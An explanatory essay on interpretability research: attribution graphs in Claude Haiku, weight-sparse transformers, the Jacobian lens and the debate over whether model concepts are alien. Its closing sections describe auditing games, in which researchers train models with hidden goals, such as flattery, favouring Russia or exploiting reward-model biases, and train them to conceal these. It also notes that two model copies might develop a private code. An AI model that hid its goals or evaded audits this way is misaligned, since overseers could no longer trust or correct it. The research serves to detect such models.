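In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers then tested the path in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. In the most direct test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

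So the model did use the intermediate step, but it also used a shortcut, a direct link in the graph from "Dallas" to "Austin". *ADAG* (2026) reports a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company.

Tests of this kind confirm a mechanism only roughly. In the graph for 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have made it answer 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

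**The planned rhyme**

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

Suppressing "rabbit" there produced a line ending in "habit", and adding "green" produced one ending in "green". The same changes had no effect at any other position. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

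This is about as close as these case studies come to reading a model's aim. The model represented an outcome before writing towards it, and researchers could see that outcome and change it. But the aim was a single word and lasted for one line, and planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned ahead in the others, or the replacement model may have had no features for those words. The researchers couldn't tell which from the graphs, and an auditor who found no sign of a harmful plan would have the same problem.

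**How often a graph helps**

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and their explanations still cover only a small fraction of what the model did. A practiced researcher could get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

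Several things are missing from the graphs even when they work as intended:

- **Attention patterns.** Because the method copies these from the original model, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, Haiku picked B. The graph linked the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.
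- **Whatever the features miss.** When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.
- **Inactive features.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which stay on unless something familiar in the question suppresses them. A wrong answer may come about because they were off, but graphs show only active features by default.

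Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues checked addition features against every pair of two-digit numbers and found that they had mislabelled several when relying only on text examples. Addition is unusually easy to check this way, and they expected labelling to be much harder for something like the many shades of refusal.

The researchers tested the graphs' predictions by switching off features in the real model. The strength of one feature's influence on another in a graph correlated fairly well, at 0.72, with the actual effect of switching the first one off. But errors built up over the layers, so predictions about effects many layers later were much worse.

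Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their method might, with luck, catch a problem in a safety audit, but that a search that found nothing would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI researchers tried changing the network instead of the tools used to interpret it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

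Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike the graphs for Haiku, this explanation includes the attention step and has no error nodes.

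**Example: a mistake predicted from a circuit**

In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit marks every opening bracket and averages these marks over the text so far. If the average is high, it outputs two brackets.

The model counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens, so a long nested list can look flatter than a short flat one. Two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, while one in 10 tokens gives 0.10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would fool the model. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count in a similar way.

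The explanation predicted failures on new kinds of input, which is stronger evidence than correctly explaining behaviour people had already seen. But the researchers worked through only three of the 20 tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They were less sure of the bracket circuit than of the quotation circuit. The bracket circuit was also less isolated, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network.

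**The price**

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and they had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger models did offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, so the approach may have room to improve, and the researchers hoped to reach roughly the level of GPT-3 with it.

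To try to interpret an ordinary model, they also trained a sparse model alongside it, with bridges that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" value in the sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model shifted towards the other mark. A second experiment worked less well. They suggest training sparse models in this way on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, since that would take far less computation than covering everything a frontier model does.

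A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to interpret, though the finding doesn't reduce the compute such training requires.

### From single mechanisms to a whole model

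These cases refute the view that neural networks are literally black boxes. Researchers have explained behaviours, edited the mechanisms and correctly predicted many of the results, including in a commercial model. The cases also support Olah's 2020 claim that people can rigorously study circuits, at least for chosen examples.

A collection of examples can't show what share of a model people understand. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They picked prompts that their tools could handle, so their results are weak evidence about other prompts. The percentages can't be combined into an overall figure either, because they measure different things. In GPT-2 small, 87 per cent was a share of one preference on one type of sentence, while the 50 per cent for the 18-layer model was a rate of agreement between two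 networks. Neither is a percentage of a model's mechanisms, since nobody has a full list of them.

More cases would help, and Anthropic has released its tracing software to the public, along with graphs it hadn't yet analysed. People from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

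In 2026 researchers began to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs, which is the slow part of the work. *ADAG* presents a pipeline that traces a graph, groups its components and describes them without human help, and tests it on questions like the one about Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) likewise reports that language models can annotate such graphs. Automation removes much of the labour, but it can't recover attention patterns or features that are missing from the graph.

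Checking an automated researcher is also difficult because the best-known circuits are in its training data, so it could seem to rediscover a circuit that it only remembers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the types of attention head in the GPT-2 circuit and refers to the published work, which it credits to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

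According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), automatic circuit finders usually average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, on the untested assumption that the model has only one mechanism for it. If the model handles a few unusual examples differently, the average will mostly reflect the common ones.

Long tasks are harder still to trace, because an attribution graph explains only a single token, while modern models working as agents write thousands of words of reasoning and use tools. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens and each graph takes one to two hours to read, one task would take a person two and a half to five working years. Most of those tokens would be trivial, but the person would have to know which ones to skip.

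*Tokengeist* (2026) handles the length of such tasks by tracing the text instead of the activations. In a customer-service conversation, an agent's answer may depend on something it said earlier, which depended on the result of a database search. Simpler methods stop at the agent's earlier statement, while Tokengeist continues back to the search result or the customer's message, which can show where a mistaken claim came from. It would be less useful for finding a hidden aim, because an aim learned in training may not come from anything in the conversation.

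## Whether the concepts inside networks are alien

The features in these case studies had familiar names. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step in connecting Dallas to Austin, much as a person would. Item 33 of Yudkowsky's list implies that such cases are exceptions, and that little of what a network computes would translate into human thinking even if people could see it clearly.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if Yudkowsky is right, and a system can't faithfully represent the meaning of human words, interpretability would yield, at best, weak correlations that don't generalise well.

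The way developers train language models gives some reason to doubt item 33. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to pick up concepts like "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early. But a network might learn to predict human writing in ways no human does, and only evidence from inside the network can settle whether it has.

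That evidence is hard to collect fairly, because researchers label what they recognise. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim says that researchers, including herself, spent years building methods as if machines knew nothing that humans don't, and that it "didn't go very well". A method that can output only human concepts cannot find an alien one. The main evidence against item 33 comes from such a method, so the words it produces matter less than the results when researchers act on them.

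### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues). The lens takes an activation from the middle of a network and lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The J-lens improves on an older method called the logit lens. A language model multiplies its final state by a table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies an earlier state by the same table. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it often gives nonsense, because the layers change how the model encodes information as well as adding to it.

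The J-lens first translates the earlier state into the final layer's encoding:

1. Run the model on a text. Take its state h(L) at layer L and one position, and its final state at that position or a later one.
2. Calculate how much each number in the final state would change if each number in h(L) changed very slightly. These rates of change form a square table called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over many pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is a single table for the layer, J(L).
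4. Multiply the state by J(L) and then by W, and sort the tokens by score.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is:

scores = W × J(L) × h(L)

The averaging removes links that hold only in one context. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a British person is discussing the Napoleonic Wars, and the concept "enemy" makes the word "France" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, that link mostly disappears, while the concept of France still makes "France" more likely.

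**Example: a model with two numbers**

Suppose a model's state has only two numbers. In the final layer, the first is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". Between layer L and the final layer, the network swaps the two numbers.

On one prompt, the state at layer L is (0.1, 0.9). The logit lens wrongly gives 0.9 for "ant", while the J-lens gives 0.9 for "spider" because it includes the swap. To replace the spider concept with the ant concept, a researcher changes the state to (0.9, 0.1) and runs the rest of the network. In a real model, where the state has thousands of numbers, the researcher exchanges the amounts along two directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

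*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Researchers built the J-lens from the effects of activations on words, so it should be connected to a model's statements about itself. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this connection, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

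The model could also hold a concept while doing something else. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word across several layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the top words changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept less active than telling it to concentrate on it, but more active than not mentioning it, much as people told not to think of a white bear have trouble avoiding the thought.

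Reasoning steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer are a harder test for item 33. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" was active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70 per cent of the time.

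The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer without affecting the reasoning. To check, the researchers compared swapping the middle step ("spider") with swapping the answer ("8") at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model was using that step before it had worked out the answer.

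A single exchange, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly active, perhaps because the model's concept didn't match any single word.

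These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of item 33. If "France" were only a human label on an alien state, it might fit the texts where researchers first saw it, but there would be little reason for it to predict how an edit changes answers about capitals, languages and continents. The label is still a rough translation of the state, since almost half of the trials failed even at double strength.

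### What survives when the named concepts are gone

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the **J-space** as the set of activations that combine only a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once.

They then measured how much of a concept lies in the J-space. For each concept, they recorded the model's state after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance. Variance scales with squared length, so the combination was about a quarter as long as the vector.

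To see what each part does, they repeated the "think of a sport" experiment with other categories, scaling the changes to the same size:

| What the researchers exchanged | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept in the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

When they also stopped the rest of the concept from reactivating the J-space, the 5 per cent fell to zero. The result was less extreme for two-step questions, where swapping the J-space part of the middle step changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the J-space was held fixed.

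The model therefore relies mostly on the small part that people can read as words when it reports a concept or reasons with it, but it does a great deal without that part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that they had inserted.

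The researchers then suppressed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge tests, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. It kept more of its mathematical ability when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the J-space had carried.

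**How much is left unexplained**

Astral Codex Ten takes the 6 to 7 per cent figure to mean that most of the model's processing of a concept happens "unconsciously", outside the part connected to its broader reasoning. That may be right, but variance is a poor measure of thought because, as *J-Space* notes, it doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. The figure would also rise if the limit of 16 directions were higher.

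Concepts outside the J-space aren't necessarily alien either. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with features from a sparse autoencoder and found that only a small fraction of the features lined up with it. The others were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the length of a line of text, which the model uses to decide where to break the line. While the model was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared on the J-lens list. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. A typesetter would understand using line length this way, although the model normally does it without any word for it.

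Sparse autoencoders have gaps too, so this comparison can't show that everything outside the J-space is as ordinary as line lengths.

### The comparison with the human brain

The title of the Anthropic paper refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work unconsciously and in parallel. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the systems can use it and the person can report it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, reviewed the paper's findings in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

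Dehaene and Naccache called the results "a landmark in consciousness research". They found it striking that nobody had designed a workspace into the model, and thought a workspace might be a general solution for any system that has to reuse its intermediate results. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team tried a test that psychologists use on people. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Suppressing "France" in the earlier part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when told to name a different one. In people, the prefrontal cortex similarly helps hold back an obvious response.

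They also listed many differences. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model computes. Human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items, while the J-space has 25 active directions. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because many of the directions are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two in any single layer. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its own experiences.

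Other reviewers were less convinced that this is a workspace. In the same collection, four researchers associated with Eleos AI, which studies possible AI consciousness, noted that a language model may not have separate specialised systems for a workspace to connect. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer Erik Hoel objected that the definition left out most of the theory's requirements, keeping mainly those that naturally accompany the ability to report.

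This dispute matters less for item 33 than for debates about consciousness, on which the Anthropic researchers took no position beyond the functions they measured. In item 33, Yudkowsky was writing about what a network's thoughts contain, and a network could have a workspace full of concepts no human shares, or human concepts without a workspace. The exchanges of "spider" and "France" are therefore better evidence about content than any resemblance to the brain.

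### Concepts without a word

The J-lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. The lens's list of top words also leaves out how concepts relate, so it might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs to which. In roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers Gurnee and colleagues sometimes couldn't make sense of the top words. They didn't know whether those cases were noise, concepts with no one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

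Only the last possibility would support Yudkowsky. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) calls such content "xeno-representations", structures that researchers can observe and map but can't translate. A xeno-representation would have no familiar parts to start from. A mermaid wouldn't qualify, because anyone who knows what people and fish are can understand one. The paper treats xeno-representations as a possibility and suggests that shapes already found for human concepts, such as circles and hierarchies, could guide a search for them.

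It would be difficult to prove that any structure is untranslatable, because modular multiplication looked unreadable until somebody rearranged the numbers by their exponents.

Neel Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found a concept that was merely hard to name. For his part of the commentary, he and two colleagues tried the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Its vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, several of which mean roughly "what does this mean?". These tokens became active on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous text. After "the drummer boy marched in line" and an unexpected line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem".

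The team then steered the model away from these tokens. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The study was preliminary and the examples were hand-picked, but the effect also appeared in repeated runs on two prompts for each type of task. Nanda suspects that English-language models have something similar that the J-lens can't find because English has no single token for it. A concept can therefore be missing from the J-lens list even if it is easy to explain to a person.

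Nanda's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results was otherwise mixed. He considered the core claims confirmed, including those about multilingual prompts, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so that experiment didn't show that Qwen had reasoned through the middle step. He thought these questions may have been too easy, and that mistakes by his team or the limits of a weaker model might explain the other failures.

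### The same concepts in other languages and other models

One of the Anthropic experiments suggests that Claude uses some of the same concepts in different languages, which there would be little reason to expect if every network invented its own concepts. The researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big". In its middle layers, the English words "big" and "bigger" were active alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long".

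Nanda was less sure what this meant. The English and Chinese words for the same thing probably have similar directions, so an exchange in English may partly be an exchange in Chinese. English tokens might also rank higher on the list simply because their scores vary more. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the character a model plays when it talks to users does change between languages. An auditor who had checked that character in English would have to check it again in Chinese.

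Different models also seem to arrange concepts in similar ways. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when compared through their J-lens directions, and the result extends to video models. Two maps of a city agree up to a rotation if all the distances match but one map has north at the top and the other has east. For two models, this would mean that if "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "chair" in one, it is in the other as well.

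Two models could share concepts that are alien to people. But language and vision models learn from very different material, so a similarity in how they arrange concepts probably reflects something about the world, which people learn from too.

### How item 33 stands

Item 33 is wrong if most of what models compute translates into human concepts and edits confirm the translation. Edits have confirmed it for many steps of reasoning in several commercial models. "Utterly alien on a staggering scale" is a bad description of a system that goes from webs to spiders to the number eight. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-space in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so it isn't just a product of that training.

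Nobody has shown that most of a network's computation can be translated into human concepts. Researchers have confirmed such translations mainly where the model reasons in steps that have names, which is where a method that lists words would do best anyway. The prediction that networks' concepts would be alien looks wrong for deliberate reasoning, but it remains open for much of the processing underneath.

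The evidence gives at most slight support to Olah's rival prediction that concepts become clearer as models approach human level. Exchanges worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, but no more often in the larger Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet.

Even a complete translation of a model's concepts into human terms would leave open what its goals are. People with opposite goals can reason with the same concepts, and so might a model and its developers.

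### The market on what researchers will decode by the end of 2026

Yudkowsky also made a prediction with a deadline, in the form of a Manifold question on whether we will have transparency into any useful internal pattern by the end of 2026. The pattern must come from a language model, and its meaning must be one that AI and cognitive science wouldn't have recognised in 2006, which he chose as a rough date for the world before deep learning. The answer depends on his judgement.

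His description rules out several kinds of finding in advance:

- **Stored facts.** Researchers had edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. AI programs could represent such facts long before 2006.
- **Spatial coordinates.** Finding a map of the world inside a model would be a "mighty" triumph, he wrote, but old video games had coordinates too.
- **Known algorithms.** These include standard statistical methods, such as linear regression and nearest-neighbour search, and learning rules that neuroscientists had described by 2006.

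He wanted to know whether anyone would understand even a little of what lets language models do things that AI couldn't do in 2006, such as inventing good jokes or holding a realistic conversation. In a comment summarised on the page in January 2025, he gave "being able to talk like a person" as an example.

A copy of the page stored on 9 May 2026 shows the question still open, with a 26 per cent chance of YES. That was about two months before the J-lens results, so the figure doesn't reflect them.

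**The candidates**

The J-space is the most prominent candidate for an alien concept, but its match with global workspace theory counts against it. Dehaene and Naccache, who published a well-known account of their own version of the theory in 2001, trace the idea to Bernard Baars in 1988. The closer the match, the more familiar the pattern would have been to a cognitive scientist in 2006. The transformer's implementation, in which word-like directions share the same units, might be new. But Yudkowsky asked what a pattern means, so a new way of storing something known probably wouldn't satisfy him.

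Other candidates have similar problems:

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | It explains how a network stores more concepts than it has neurons | It concerns storage, not what the concepts mean |
| Modular addition using angles | Nobody programmed the method | It uses school trigonometry, in a network that isn't a language model |
| Planning a rhyme | The planned word affects the words before it | Poets and early AI programs also planned ahead |
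| Qwen's "what does this mean?" tokens | Suppressing them makes the model miss jokes | They mark a puzzle without showing how the model solves it |
| The assistant's reactions while reading | They appear only clearly after training as an assistant | People also react while they listen |

The last of these comes from another Anthropic experiment, in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Partway through the user's sentence, "unsafe" and "dangerous" were active in the finished model. In the same model before assistant training, "pain", "now" and "feels" were active instead. When the finished model played a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active at the start of its turn.

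Of these examples, a network keeping track of the character it is playing while it reads someone else's words is perhaps the closest to something that only a modern language model does. It is also relevant to talking like a person. But psychologists in 2006 already had theories of how people monitor their own behaviour, and the words on the list don't explain how the model holds a conversation. The Qwen result comes closest to Yudkowsky's remark about jokes, but it is preliminary. As the question is worded, NO looks more likely than YES.

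**Two predictions that pull apart**

The same evidence can count against Yudkowsky's item 33 and support his side of the market. If researchers look inside a model and find representations of spiders, countries and planned rhymes, the contents are less alien than he expected. But a scientist in 2006 would have recognised these concepts, so they don't count towards a YES. For a YES, someone has to find a pattern that nobody knew in 2006 but that people can understand now.

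If researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, there are two possible explanations. Models may use only familiar concepts, and owe their new abilities to the number of concepts and the ways they combine them. In that case item 33 is wrong and the market should still resolve NO. Or researchers may be finding familiar concepts because those are the ones they can identify with their tools, while unfamiliar concepts give models the abilities that AI lacked in 2006. Then Yudkowsky could be right on both counts.

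The Spanish experiment fits either explanation. Researchers could edit one word to change which language the model named, but could not change the language it wrote in. Writing fluent Spanish on any subject was well beyond the AI of 2006, and nobody has yet worked out how the model does it.

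## Tests on models with a planted goal

Auditors studying an ordinary model can't check their findings against a known answer, because nobody knows for certain what the model's goal is. Researchers can create a known answer by training a goal into a model themselves. In an auditing game, they give that model to people or AI agents who don't know the goal and see whether they find it. Olah's team played an early version in 2019 with altered image networks. Games with language models now give the best estimates of how often a search would find a hidden goal.

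### How researchers plant a goal and hide it

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

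- **Demonstrations.** Another model acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones and trained the target on all of them.
- **Documents.** The target trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had supposedly shown the behaviour. It then began to act as the documents described.

At this stage the models often confessed when asked. To stop them, the researchers used an automated system to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite the replies to remove anything revealing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies and trained the others with KTO, a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

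Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a more elaborate goal for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model tries to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly, including exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with this goal. The model was first trained on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases included a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

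To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind these habits. Noticing chocolate in every recipe isn't enough.

### Human teams and AI auditors

Three of the four human teams that played the Marks game found the hidden objective. Their techniques included SAEs, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery*. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier versions of this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data.

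Four teams are too few to measure a success rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent won 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. That rate may be too high, since the researchers had developed the agents on the same game.

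Winning depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, but the two overlapped. Agents could win with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may have worked largely as a complicated way of searching for text that revealed the goal, which would be little help in finding a goal that had arisen without such text.

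### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into ordinary sentences. Researchers start with three copies of the same model and train two of them:

1. The **target model** stays fixed. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activation, h, at one layer and one token.
2. The **verbalizer** receives h in the middle of a fixed prompt, in the place where a word's list of numbers would normally go. It writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens.
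3. The **reconstructor** reads only that description and outputs a guess at the original activation, ĥ. It keeps only the layers up to the one where the researchers recorded h.
4. The pair receives a score for how close ĥ is to h. The error is |h − ĥ|².
5. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

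The researchers report how much better the pair does than a guess that is always the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the NLA ÷ error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70 per cent of the variance. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent.

The score doesn't depend on whether people can understand the descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information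 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs to steer the model. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

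Like SAEs, NLAs don't require an auditor to name the concept in advance. If the verbalizer's output mentions a reward model when nobody asked about one, that is better evidence than a "yes" to a leading question.

### The auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Haiku variant to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked knowledge of the Marks paper. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. When they could not search the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

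In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. The NLA's descriptions identified the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The NLA helped agents connect odd habits to the reasons for them, but it didn't help them find many more such habits.

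These are the best results so far for reading an unknown goal from a model's activations. But agents with an NLA still failed in about six games out of seven, and two features of the experiment probably helped them.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the planted goal. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the copied weights had already been trained on them, so some of what the verbalizer wrote about reward models may have come from that earlier training. This makes the test less pure but not unrealistic, because a developer auditing its own model could also start from a copy of it.

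The second problem is harder to excuse, because someone looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used in their general evaluations, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

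When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional Oxford paper, they often found the paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. They did worse when they could search the data from every stage of training, because they assumed the problem had begun in the later stages, and in this setting the NLA helped.

### Invented details and other failures

NLA descriptions include false claims. One description of the rabbit poem referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. An auditor can catch this kind of error by rereading the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Broad themes are more reliable than details. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, an NLA might identify the dynasty correctly but name a king or a source that isn't in the passage. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are also more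 likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued.

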